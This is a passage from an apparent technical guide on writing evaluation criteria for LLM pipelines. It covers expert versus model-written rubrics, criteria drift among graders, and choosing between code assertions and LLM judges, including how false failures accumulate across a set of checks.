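Reading outputs helped the experts notice presentation problems. In the nutrition scenarios, their average number of criteria about whether the answer was understandable rose from zero to 4.2 after they saw the outputs. Both groups also added criteria when they found something wrong or missing. One dietitian required the answer to say that sugar was "high", not "likely high", above a certain threshold.

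When given the outputs, models mostly wrote criteria that required what the outputs already contained. One added a criterion that the response should explain the next steps in an equation one by one, but a teacher wanted it to stop after the first step so that the student could try it. Another model required an explanation of the glycaemic index, a term that a dietitian wanted to keep out. A model that writes criteria from flawed outputs can therefore end up requiring the flaws.

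Outputs can influence people too. After reading them, all three groups wrote more criteria about features the outputs already had, such as bullet points or an encouraging tone. Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend asking experts for criteria before they see any outputs, and bringing them back to review outputs if the budget allows. They suggest collecting lay users' criteria during ordinary usability tests, and having models write the basic checks that the prompt covers, without showing them any outputs.

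The study is small, and the models might have done better with more detailed instructions. The researchers compared only the content of the criteria. They did not test whether a judge grades more accurately with the experts' lists, or try their recommended workflow on a real project.

### How closely model-written rubrics match expert ones

Several studies from 2026 did test how different criteria affect scores. They use *rubrics*, written lists of criteria, often weighted, that a judge or a person applies to an output. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses from earlier datasets that recorded which response people preferred. Annotators wrote a rubric for each task without seeing the responses. Judges then picked the response they expected people to prefer, using either these rubrics or rubrics they wrote themselves.

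Accuracy was 27% lower with the model-written rubrics. According to Zhang and colleagues, models were good at checking explicit instructions but missed requirements that a person would infer. For example, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the prompt doesn't mention them. The researchers chose difficult pairs, and in many of them the worse response was longer or better formatted, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary outputs.

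*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared rubrics from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with those physicians wrote for HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. A judge scored the same answers to 300 questions with both kinds of rubric. The correlation between the two resulting rankings was 0.43, where 1 would mean an identical order. It rose to 0.55 when the researchers gave the model 20 physician-written rubrics for similar questions. A team with good criteria from an earlier pipeline can try giving them to the model in the same way.

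One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. The physicians' rubric covered what to do about particular complications, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord slips out first. It also penalised advising manoeuvres that a person in labour cannot do on herself. The model's criteria, such as recommending an urgent transfer and listing danger signs, were sensible but general.

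The model's rubric also had a scoring error. Five of its ten criteria had positive points, totalling 17, and the other five had negative points, totalling −17. The negative points were meant to punish bad advice, but the model had attached them to descriptions of good behaviour, such as "does not downplay the urgency". Because the judge adds the points for every criterion that a response meets, an answer that met all ten would score zero. Errors like this may help explain why the model's unaided rubrics gave an average score of −0.035, compared with 0.366 for the physicians' rubrics. When the model was given similar rubrics, its new rubric for this question still repeated the error in one criterion.

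Rubrics written by newer models still fall well short of experts' rubrics. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write rubrics for professional, consumer and health tasks and used them to rank eight responses to each task. The average correlation with rankings from expert rubrics was 0.36 for a single draft and 0.43 after two rounds of automatic refinement. In the most useful step of the first round, the model wrote deliberately weak responses with defects that the draft rubric might miss. A second model call listed the defects, and a third added criteria for any the rubric had missed. Even with refinement, Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the result.

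Some of the disagreement may come from the experts. Tkachenko and colleagues left out one benchmark's chemistry tasks because the expert rubrics contained vague criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision. Physicians had written the answers that averaged only 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics. An expert's criteria therefore need checking against real outputs too.

### Looking for differences between outputs

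Comparing several attempts at the same task can reveal gaps in a list of criteria that looked complete. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) includes the example of a request to add a Total column to one sheet of a workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. A reasonable rubric would require a column labelled Total, correct sums and no changes to other sheets.

Suppose one attempt totals each row with a formula and another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers. Both pass, although the pasted totals will be wrong as soon as someone edits a monthly figure. A third attempt uses formulas but also changes the style of a heading on another sheet. The rubric doesn't specify whether that counts as a change, so the verdict depends on the judge.

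RubricCraft automates this comparison and looks for four kinds of defect:

- An *unfair* criterion fails attempts that did what the user wanted. A high failure rate is a warning sign, but someone has to check whether the attempts or the criterion are at fault.
- An *incomplete* rubric has no criterion for an important difference between attempts, such as formulas versus fixed numbers.
- A *non-discriminative* criterion gives every attempt the same verdict. It may still be worth keeping, since every attempt might correctly obey a safety rule.
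- A *non-checkable* criterion does not give the judge enough to decide on, so its verdict may change when it grades the same attempt again.

One model agent attempts the task several times, a second grades the attempts and cites evidence, a third looks for defects, and a fourth rewrites the rubric. The cycle repeats without human involvement until the rubric passes or the system reaches its round limit.

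Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the rubrics on three recent models' attempts at 259 spreadsheet tasks. They counted an output as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells that should have changed matched a reference solution. RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of the 312 wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote from only the task and the original workbook. Of the 190 outputs that the benchmark's own checker accepted, RubricCraft's rubrics failed none and the other rubrics failed 2.6%.

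This improvement did not come from comparing attempts. When drafting its rubrics, RubricCraft had access to the differences between the reference solution and the original workbook, which the simpler method lacked. The main test also used only one attempt at a time to find defects. In repeated grading of one model's outputs, the first drafts passed 32.7% of the wrong outputs and the repaired rubrics passed 32.1%, nearly the same share.

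A separate test using attempts from all three models better shows what comparison can do. It led to repairs on 20 tasks where a single attempt had revealed no problem. Reviewer agents audited 19 of those repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, four regressions and four neutral. They also found that the reference solution was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks.

But rubrics repaired in this way passed 40.6% of the same model's wrong outputs, up from 32.1% with single-attempt repairs. Some of those outputs may have been counted as wrong only because the reference was wrong. In other cases the repair made the rubric worse, for instance by accepting a mistake that all three models had made.

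Comparing outputs is safer when a person decides what each difference means. If one product description gives the price and another doesn't, the developer can decide in a few seconds whether that matters. Attune, a tool covered in the later section on interfaces, has its own method for discovering criteria.

### Who should propose criteria first

EvalGen's *Infer* option has the model suggest criteria before the developer has written any. This helps people who don't know where to begin, which is a common problem. Vir and colleagues say that coming up with criteria is harder than implementing them, and Szymanski and colleagues found that people struggled to turn their reactions to an output into clear statements.

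Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues against letting the model draft the criteria first. People who see a model's answer before forming their own opinion tend to anchor on it, and under time pressure they may approve it with little thought. A developer reviewing eight plausible criteria might delete one and reword another without noticing that a ninth is missing. The same concern applies to the check of the *PROMPTEVALS* lists, where reviewers made very few corrections to criteria that a model had written.

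Dietz doesn't want experts to work entirely without help either, because giving a long answer a single overall score is tiring and people do it inconsistently. The proposed tool has experts decide what matters, while a model handles the wording and the searching. It is designed for comparing systems that answer the same question, and its criteria are called *nuggets*, which are single pieces of information that a good answer should contain or avoid. The process has four steps:

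1. The expert reads answers in random order, without knowing which system wrote them. They highlight important passages or type short notes, and label each point as something an answer must have, should have or avoid. In a report on Mexico's avocado industry, an expert might highlight a sentence about criminal groups and note that crime rose with the fruit's popularity.
2. A model rewrites the highlight and note as one self-contained question, such as how growing demand for avocados has contributed to crime in Mexico. The expert can edit the wording.
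3. The expert clicks "Check Impact" to see which answers the model matches to the nugget, with a grade and a supporting quotation for each. If the wording is too narrow it will match almost nothing, and if it is too broad it will match nearly everything.
4. Once the model has graded every answer on every nugget, the expert checks whether the resulting ranking of the systems seems right. They can change the weights or look at the effect of a single nugget.

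The model cannot add its own nuggets, so every criterion traces back to something a person marked or wrote. The impact check would be useful in any tool of this kind, because it shows experts the effect of a criterion's wording before they commit to it.

The paper presents a prototype and reports no user study, so it does not show that experts using the tool produce better criteria than people who edit a model's suggestions. The research it cites on anchoring concerns people who review a model's decisions. Anchoring could well affect people drafting criteria too, but that would need to be tested. A strict ban on suggestions also has a drawback, because a model's suggestions may include an instruction from a long prompt that the expert has forgotten.

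Dietz also disagrees with Szymanski and colleagues about when experts should first see outputs. Dietz shows outputs at the start because people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can list its qualities. Szymanski and colleagues want experts to write criteria first, so that the outputs don't narrow their thinking. A team can combine the two by having people write a short list of criteria from the task alone and then extend it while reading outputs. The model can suggest criteria after that, when its suggestions are less likely to steer anyone.

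### Combining the sources

The following procedure uses the sources in that order. No study has tested the whole sequence, but each step addresses a weakness described above. The examples come from the product-description pipeline.

1. Write criteria before looking at any outputs. Ten minutes per task was enough in the study of experts and lay users. If the subject needs specialist knowledge, ask an expert, and press for exact limits and named examples. A shop selling food supplements might need a list of health claims that it cannot legally make.
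2. Go through the prompt's edit history, if there is one, and turn each added instruction into a criterion. For each deleted instruction, decide whether the requirement still applies.
3. Generate several descriptions of the same few products, preferably with more than one model. Highlight anything especially good or bad, and note where the descriptions differ. Decide whether each difference matters, and write a criterion if it does. Look separately for faults that all the descriptions share, since comparing them won't reveal those.
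4. Now ask a model for criteria. Give it the prompt but not the outputs, along with criteria from similar pipelines if you have them. Use separate requests to draft the list, find missing instructions and remove weak items. Then have the model write a bad description that would meet every criterion so far. If it succeeds, something is missing from the list.
5. Merge the lists and remove duplicates. Each remaining criterion should cover one thing that a judge or a function can decide from the input and the output. If the criteria carry points, work out the score of an ideal description to catch any reversed signs. Keep important rules that every sample obeys, such as the ban on links, because a later output may break them.
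6. Try each criterion on a few outputs and read the ones it fails. Reword it if it fails good descriptions or if its verdict changes when you run it again. Keep a note of where each criterion came from, so that the right person can settle any dispute about it.

The list is then ready for a first round of grading, which will probably change it again. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

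## Why people change their criteria while grading

EvalGen chooses assertions by comparing them with a person's grades, so it relies on that person applying the same standard throughout. When Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use the tool, five revised their criteria as they went. Grading outputs can change people's criteria or how they interpret them, an effect called *criteria drift*.

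### The EvalGen user study

The researchers recruited through a post on Twitter and took the first nine people who had built LLM pipelines for a company or product. The group included software engineers, machine-learning scientists, startup executives and consultants. Each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes on a video call while thinking aloud.

Participants were given a pipeline in which GPT-3.5-Turbo extracted named entities, such as people and companies, from 100 tweets. The prompt instructed the model to write a bulleted list of up to three well-known entities per tweet, each with a one-sentence description, and not to extract hashtags as entities. Three participants changed the prompt, and one of them switched the task to sentiment analysis.

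Participants began by skimming the 100 outputs. Six then asked EvalGen to suggest criteria, and a seventh wrote one criterion before doing the same. The other two first graded five to ten outputs, marking two to four of them bad, and then asked for suggestions. Participants generally deleted some suggested criteria and added one or two of their own. While EvalGen wrote the assertions, some people stopped after ten grades and others kept grading for up to ten minutes.

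After a few minutes with the report card, all nine participants ran the chosen assertions on all 100 outputs. Eight checked the results by looking down each assertion's column for failed outputs. That finds good outputs that the assertion wrongly failed, but not bad outputs that every assertion passed. The ninth read across the rows, which can reveal both. Three participants went back to revise their criteria, and more than half said they would have liked to with more time.

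Eight participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted. They were less sure about the finished assertions. Asked whether the assertions aligned with their grades, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), they answered:

| Participant | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | P7 | P8 | P9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

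The median rating is 4, the middle of the scale. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria. Five participants said things like "I guess" in a questioning tone as they graded. P4 and P9, who graded first, gave ratings of 4 and 5, but two people are too few to show whether grading first helped.

### New criteria and new readings of old ones

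The same five participants showed two forms of criteria drift. They wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had.

While grading, participant P9 found rules that the prompt did not contain. P2 and P8 reinterpreted the criterion that extracted entities must be proper nouns. At first they marked an output bad if any entity was not a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

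The rule about hashtags caused a different problem. Some outputs copied a hashtag such as #Nike, while others dropped the symbol and listed Nike as an entity. P7 had not considered whether dropping the symbol was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," P7 said. P5 decided that a name appearing only in a hashtag should not be extracted, whereas P9 wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave P5 and P9 the same assertion, which searched the output for a # character and matched P9's grades but not P5's.

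Drift can make EvalGen choose the wrong assertion. Suppose a developer grades 16 outputs with three entities each. In each half of the batch, four outputs have three proper nouns, three have two and one has none. The developer requires all three to be proper nouns for the first eight outputs, then relaxes the rule to at least two for the rest. EvalGen has one candidate assertion for each version of the rule:

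| Grades used | Assertion | Coverage | FFR | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first given | All three | 5/5 = 1.00 | 3/11 = 0.27 | 0.84 |
| As first given | At least two | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0/11 = 0 | 0.57 |
| After regrading | All three | 2/2 = 1.00 | 6/14 = 0.43 | 0.73 |
| After regrading | At least two | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0/14 = 0 | 1.00 |

With the original grades, EvalGen would choose the strict assertion, which the developer no longer wants. Changing three early grades from bad to good reverses the choice.

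Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. P8 instead twice marked an output bad only to match previous grades. This keeps the labels consistent, but it also preserves a standard the grader has abandoned.

### Can criteria be fixed before grading?

Shankar and colleagues argue that people cannot completely determine their criteria before judging outputs. People need criteria to grade, but while grading they find faults and borderline cases they had not thought of, and deciding those cases changes the criteria. Since the cases depend on the prompt and the model, changing either one can lead people to revise their criteria again.

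The study supports the modest claim that a list of criteria written in advance will usually have gaps, but it is weaker evidence that some criteria *cannot* be settled in advance. A careful reader could have noticed before seeing any output that "do not extract hashtags as entities" has two meanings. The participants were also working on someone else's pipeline, with no users of their own to tell them whether a stray common noun mattered. The study had no comparison group that spent the same time thinking about the task without seeing outputs, and that thinking might also have led people to revise their lists.

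Older research shows that people also change their criteria when no language model is involved. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) describes *concept evolution*, in which people's idea of a category changes as they label examples of it. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports a test in which nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times, and the labels shifted significantly for six of the nine. The experts were sorting existing pages, so they cannot have been adjusting their standards to suit a language model's abilities.

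### Four explanations for a changed grade

A changed grade can mean that the person has worked out what they want, has adapted to what the model can do, is grading inconsistently, or is reading a vague criterion differently. Only some of these justify changing the standard.

In Szymanski and colleagues' study of experts, lay users and models, a dietitian added a rule against paleo diets and carb cycling after seeing an output that recommended them. This is a clear case of learning. The output reminded the dietitian of something that would matter whichever model wrote the advice, so the rule belongs in the standard.

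The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns is harder to classify. P2 and P8 may have realised that one common noun does little harm, or they may have lowered their standard because the model kept failing to meet it. Szymanski and colleagues were similarly unsure whether their own results showed genuine drift or "overfitting" to particular outputs. Lowering the standard can be a reasonable product decision. A common noun might be acceptable in a list of suggested tags, even though it would corrupt a database of companies. But someone should make that decision openly, because once the criterion allows a fault, the evaluator stops reporting it.

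People also give different answers to the same question for no apparent reason. This kind of inconsistency justifies collecting better grades, but not rewriting the criteria. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of responses and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and were least consistent where they had originally called one response only slightly better. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators who rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale repeated their exact rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the question. On average, their ratings changed by at most a third of a point.

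Vague wording can cause disagreements that look like drift even when nobody has changed their mind. P5 and P9 disagreed about hashtags because the instruction allowed two readings. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) points out that people interpret a category differently when labelling guidelines are incomplete or ambiguous, and that screening out poor workers does not solve this. The remedy is to choose one reading and write it down.

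The grades alone rarely show which explanation is right, but a few simple tests can help:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what one wanted | The person gives a reason unrelated to the model, and applies the new rule to earlier outputs and to another model's outputs | The criterion, and the earlier grades it affects |
| Adapting to the model | People who have just read weak outputs grade a shared set more leniently than people who have just read strong ones | Nothing, unless whoever is responsible for the product accepts the lower standard |
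| Inconsistency or fatigue | Repeated grades differ without a reason, or become less reliable late in a session | The grading process: shorter sessions, repeated items or a second grader |
| Vague wording | Two people disagree in the same way each time, and agree once the wording is clearer | The wording, and the grades of cases it left open |

Amershi's study used a chi-square test of symmetry, which helps to separate a shift in standards from random inconsistency. If a person is merely inconsistent, about as many labels should change from good to bad as from bad to good. With *b* changes in one direction and *c* in the other, the statistic for two labels is:

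$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if labels were equally likely to change in either direction. At 81.7% consistency, about 37 of 200 labels change. If 19 change in one direction and 18 in the other, the value is 0.03, which looks like noise. A split of 30 and 7 gives 14.3, well above the threshold. The test cannot identify the cause of a shift, which may just be a tired grader becoming more lenient. It can also miss real changes that cancel out, as when someone relaxes one criterion and tightens another.

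### Later evidence

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) studied how stable expert ratings are over weeks. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one from a published paper. The published idea was the same in both rounds, though participants did not know it would return. Participants rated every idea from 0 to 10 for overall quality and scored it on eight attributes, such as originality and clarity.

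The repeated idea's average rating rose by 0.44 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, which is not clear evidence that people became more generous. Individual ratings varied much more. Their test–retest reliability was 0.586, where 1 means perfect agreement, and one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from ordinary variation. The researchers found no significant change in how much weight participants gave each quality. Despite the paper's title, participants seem more likely to have applied fairly stable priorities inconsistently than to have changed their criteria.

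Zhang, Wang and Chen also tested tuning a system to one round of ratings. They adjusted a judge to match the first-round ratings and used it to select the AI-generated ideas for the second round. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. After the researchers subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, the difference was −0.16, and they concluded that the gain had disappeared. But the confidence interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real gain of 0.29 is still possible. The estimate is imprecise because each person's scores were corrected with a single noisy rating. Nearly half the ideas were also the same in both rounds, which left less room for improvement.

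*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) is an ethnographic study that shows criteria changing during a project. A researcher joined a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot that advises instructors on teaching, and recorded 70.8 hours of observations. The team held three 90-minute workshops, each with two teaching experts, to improve a draft list of criteria for a judge.

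The experts first made the criteria more descriptive. They then compared chatbot outputs with the judge's scores, found disagreements, and tried to fix them by clarifying the wording, adjusting the scales and adding context. These edits were minor and mostly to wording, and the experts made no major structural changes after using the chatbot themselves. They may have revised less than they otherwise would have, because they could not rerun the judge to see the effect of an edit, and some wanted more time to think.

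The experts also found it so tedious to rate whole conversations and justify each rating that the developers took over the task. The developers treated a criterion as possibly unimportant if most outputs scored perfectly on it. That makes sense for comparing two models, but the criterion may still be needed to catch a fault in a later version.

No direct replication of the EvalGen user study appears to have been published. The closest study is Szymanski and colleagues' comparison of experts, lay users and models, which they say confirms criteria drift. All the groups wrote about as many criteria after seeing the outputs as before. But the instructions asked participants to refine their criteria or add more at that stage, so some change was almost guaranteed. The study also had no group that got a second session without outputs. In contrast, users of the tool Attune seldom returned to their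 criteria.

### Whether criteria eventually settle

Shankar and colleagues doubt that another hour or two of grading would have settled the EvalGen participants' criteria. Participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, so new outputs could always prompt further changes. The researchers compare this to the law, where courts keep refining standards as new cases arrive.

Their answer is convincing for a pipeline that keeps changing. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a similar process without human graders. An automated method compared a model's responses during training and added criteria for weaknesses as they appeared, including a criterion against listing too many details. When a model's behaviour changes, its evaluator may need new criteria even if nobody's preferences have changed.

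However, no session in the study lasted long enough to show whether criteria would eventually settle for a single prompt and model. Developers can check this for their own pipeline by counting how many criteria each new batch of outputs leads them to add or change. If 40 randomly chosen outputs reveal no new kind of fault, then at 95% confidence the faults still missing from the list affect fewer than about 7% of outputs, assuming the grader would recognise those faults. A rare but serious fault could still be missing, and a new prompt or model would require a fresh check.

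### How to grade when criteria may change

A developer should grade a first batch before turning the criteria into assertions. P2 thought EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples first. The developer can still write a few essential requirements before seeing any outputs, as advised earlier, as long as they treat that list as a draft.

Each bad grade should have a short reason, such as "lists Nike, which appears only in a hashtag". Reasons help distinguish a new rule from a change of mood, and they help when rewriting the list of criteria. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), a model uses experts' written critiques to decide whether to keep or strengthen each existing criterion, and adds new ones only where the critiques reveal a gap. Borderline outputs that a person approves should also have a note, since a later change in the criteria is most likely to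 affect them.

Grading each criterion separately makes these records more useful. Four EvalGen participants asked for this, and three found it hard to keep every criterion in mind while giving one overall grade. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating model answers merged several criteria into a few general impressions and favoured answers with more references, whether or not those references were credible. Separate grades take extra time, so they are best reserved for criteria that need human judgment.

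Every grade should also record which version of the criteria the person was using, along with the prompt and model that produced the output. For the tweet pipeline, the version history might look like this:

| Version | Change | Reason | Outputs to regrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All entities must be proper nouns | First draft | None |
| 2 | At least two thirds must be proper nouns | One common noun does no harm in a list of suggested tags | Those that failed this criterion |
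| 3 | A name that appears only in a hashtag does not count as an entity | The old wording allowed two readings | Those whose tweets contain a hashtag |
| 4 | Each description must be one sentence | Several outputs had long descriptions | All, using code |

Which outputs need regrading depends on whether the developer relaxed or tightened a criterion. Relaxing a criterion can only turn failures into passes, so only the outputs that failed it need regrading. After tightening one, only the outputs that passed it do. If the developer had recorded only an overall grade for each output, they would have to recheck every bad output after relaxing a criterion, including those that were bad for other reasons.

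*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes relabelling examples automatically when a new definition gives an exact answer, and asking people only about ambiguous cases. Version 4 of the tweet criteria suits automatic relabelling, but version 3 may need a person to decide whether a name appears elsewhere in the tweet in another form.

A developer who can't yet decide how to grade a type of borderline output can group the examples and decide later. Kulesza and colleagues call this *structured labelling*. In Amershi's illustration, someone labelling pictures of cats puts lions and cat posters into their own tagged groups, and can later move a whole group from one label to the other. People using the technique revised their labels more often and labelled more consistently than people with an ordinary labelling tool. *Machine Teaching* (2017) makes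 the same case with pages about botanical gardens, which a person might first include in the gardening category and later exclude. If those pages already have their own label, the person can change the category with one decision instead of searching through every page.

Finally, each new batch should include a few outputs the person has already graded, with the old grades hidden. Five repeats in a batch of 25 add little work, and over several batches the developer can see how often the grader changes a verdict when the criteria have stayed the same. If verdicts on the repeats change as often as the verdicts that prompted a proposed revision, the developer should try clearer wording or a less tired grader before changing the standard.

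## Implementing the criteria and choosing a set of assertions

After a first round of grading, the developer has a revised list of criteria and some graded outputs. Each criterion needs an implementation, either code or an LLM judge. The developer must also choose which assertions to run together, because assertions that each work well alone can together wrongly fail most of the good outputs.

### When to use code and when to use a judge

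Code suits criteria that depend on the exact text of an output, and judges suit criteria that depend on its meaning:

| Criterion | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At most 300 words | Code | Counting is exact |
| Valid JSON with a price field | Code | A parser settles the question |
| Contains the shop's legal notice word for word | Code | The developer knows the text in advance |
| Friendly tone | Judge | No list of words defines it |
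| Mentions no weakness of the product | Judge | A complaint can take any wording |
| Makes no claim that the input doesn't support | Judge that also sees the input | It means comparing two texts |
| Mentions the film's genre | Either | A search works for "comedy" but misses "sci-fi" if the database has "science fiction" |

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends using code where possible and an LLM judge where necessary. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject a valid output that takes an unexpected form. A judge handles varied outputs better but costs more. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), a benchmark of how well models obey constraints, similarly uses a judge only for the semantic, business and legal constraints that simple rules can't check.

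An LLM judge and code may give different verdicts even when a criterion contains a number. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) applied both to numeric limits such as budgets and durations. The code flagged 0.5% of the checks, while the judge marked 3.9% as not satisfied. The judge could also mark a limit as "stretched", so the extra verdicts aren't necessarily mistakes. But code is enough for a developer who only wants to compare a number with a limit.

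Code can also approximate a subjective judgement, with some loss of accuracy. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short programs that score a response on features such as whether it stays on topic. For each of five datasets, they kept fewer than 20 programs and combined the programs' votes to predict which of two responses people preferred. The programs were right 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 85.7% for the best LLM judge, GPT-5. They matched a judge with 13 billion parameters and ran 47 times as fast. The system can also send the pairs with the least certain predictions to an LLM judge, which makes sense when there are too many outputs for the LLM to judge all of them.

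### What EvalGen's participants wanted from each

All nine participants in the EvalGen study wanted both code assertions and LLM judges. They generally preferred code for checking formatting, counts, and required or forbidden phrases. P2 chose a judge whenever no Python function came to mind immediately. P8 liked judges because they were more forgiving of outputs in an unexpected format. P6 and P8 wanted judges for their own pipelines, where most criteria were "fuzzy".

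Participants generally liked having EvalGen use their grades to choose among judges, but P2, P5 and P7 wanted to read the code candidates and choose one themselves. P5 usually had an implementation in mind and could check a function faster by reading it than by grading outputs. P7 would read a function of up to about ten lines but would check a longer one by its results. All the participants were experienced programmers, so a tool for product managers might need to show results for short functions too.

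Five participants found LLM judges harder to trust than code assertions, partly because code was easier to edit. Three doubted that judges would work for monitoring a production pipeline. Yet the code assertions more obviously failed to match what participants wanted. This doesn't show that the judges were more accurate, because anyone can see a mistake in a short function by reading it, but a judge's mistake only shows up on the outputs where it happens.

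P3 also wanted a separate limit on the false failure rate (FFR) for each criterion, because only some failures are tolerable. A shop might accept a tone judge that wrongly fails one good description in ten, but not a price check with the same error rate.

### How a criterion becomes the wrong code

SPADE's faulty check for "avoid unrelated ideas" searches for phrases a model might use when it *admits* that something is unrelated. In simplified form:

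```python
def avoids_unrelated_ideas(response):
    text = response.lower()
    return ("unrelated" not in text and
            "did not find anything related" not in text)
```

Suppose a customer asks a bicycle shop's chatbot about refunds. The function wrongly passes the reply "Refunds take five days. Bananas are rich in potassium." If the shop's documents don't mention refunds, the function also wrongly fails the honest reply "I did not find anything related to refunds." A longer list of phrases would not fix either error. A judge could instead answer the question "Does the response contain anything that does not help with the customer's request?"

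In other translations, the idea is sensible but the details are wrong. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for tool use, a model wrote a check for Markdown formatting that required a heading, a list and emphasised text. Human reviewers changed it to accept any one of the three. They also removed a word-count rule that the model had added to a check for valid JSON. With that rule, an overlong response would have failed two assertions for one fault, and the developer might have looked for a formatting problem that didn't exist.

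Checks can also count the wrong text. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a response with five sentences and a block of code. The checker counted eight sentences because it treated full stops inside the code as sentence endings. Removing code blocks before counting fixed the error. Another check recognised only code blocks surrounded by backticks, so it missed the indented blocks that 23 models had written, which are also valid Markdown.

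Mistakes like these mostly cause good outputs to fail. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders used in model training, found that at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct. But the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, an FFR of 7% to 14%. On general science questions, where answers vary more in form, the FFR is 42% to 65%. Anthropic reports that in a test of Claude Opus 4.5, a grader expecting "96.124991…" rejected "96.12".

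Testing the assertions on a few handwritten outputs will catch many of these errors before the developer uses any grades to check them. For each assertion, the developer can write one clearly bad output, one ordinary good output and one good output in an unusual form. For the Markdown check, the unusual output might be a description with subheadings but no list. It also helps to keep one complete output that should pass every assertion, because any assertion it fails is wrong.

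### Why good assertions can make a bad set

An evaluator fails an output if any of its assertions does, so false failures accumulate. Suppose ten assertions each wrongly fail 5% of good outputs, and their mistakes are independent. The FFR of the set is then:

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

To keep the set's FFR at 20%, each of the ten assertions would need an FFR of about 2.2%. A developer can't measure such a low rate with a small sample, since one mistake among 20 good outputs is already 5%. Measuring the FFR of the whole set directly is easier.

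The mistakes may overlap, or they may fall on different outputs. Shankar and colleagues give limits that hold either way. The FFR of a set is at least as high as that of its worst assertion, and at most the sum of all the individual rates:

$$\max_j \text{FFR}(f_j) \;\le\; \text{FFR}(F') \;\le\; \sum_j \text{FFR}(f_j)$$

Here F′ is the set and each f<sub>j</sub> is one of its assertions. For the ten assertions above, the result could range from 5% to 50%.

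SPADE generated 106 candidate assertions from the 16 prompt versions of its fashion pipeline, which a startup used to suggest outfits for events. Of these, 67 had an individual FFR of at most 25%, but together those 67 wrongly failed 88% of the good outputs. If their mistakes had been independent, an average FFR of about 3% per assertion would have been enough to produce that result.

Sets of judges have the same problem. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) describe 21 judges that monitor MagicSchool AI's teaching tools, each looking for one kind of failure. Half the judges each flagged at most 1.9% of the 2,482 test cases, but together the 21 flagged 2,086 cases, or 84%. This was partly because flags add up across judges, and partly because a few judges flagged far more than the rest. The judge for shallow answers alone flagged 55% of the cases. The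 team confirmed only 24 of the 4,002 flags as real failures.

The team reduced the false alarms in three main ways. It chose a suitable model for each judge. It ran many of the judges up to five times per case and counted a failure only if every run failed. It also told judges to ignore doubtful or isolated problems, and told 11 of the judges to assess the response as a whole instead of failing it for any item on a checklist. Each checklist item in a judge's prompt is another chance to fail, so false failures accumulate as they do across a set of assertions.

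After these changes, the judges raised 88 flags, 43 of them for real failures. They also caught all 570 severe failures the team had created as a test. Those failures were deliberately unambiguous, so the test doesn't show how many borderline faults the more lenient judges miss. Running a judge several times also can't correct a mistake that it makes every time.

Another option is to let only some assertions fail an output on their own, or none. Anthropic describes weighted scoring, where the combined score has to reach a threshold, and hybrids in which some checks must pass while others only add to the score. For the product descriptions, an invented quotation could fail an output immediately, while a missing subheading or a flat tone would fail it only in combination with other problems. This reduces false failures, but the developer has to choose weights and a threshold, and a low score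 is harder to explain than a failed assertion.

### Choosing the smallest acceptable set

SPADE keeps the rule that any failed assertion fails the output, and limits accumulation by choosing all the assertions at once. The developer sets a minimum coverage, α (alpha), and a maximum FFR, τ (tau). From all the candidates F, SPADE looks for the smallest set F′ that satisfies both:

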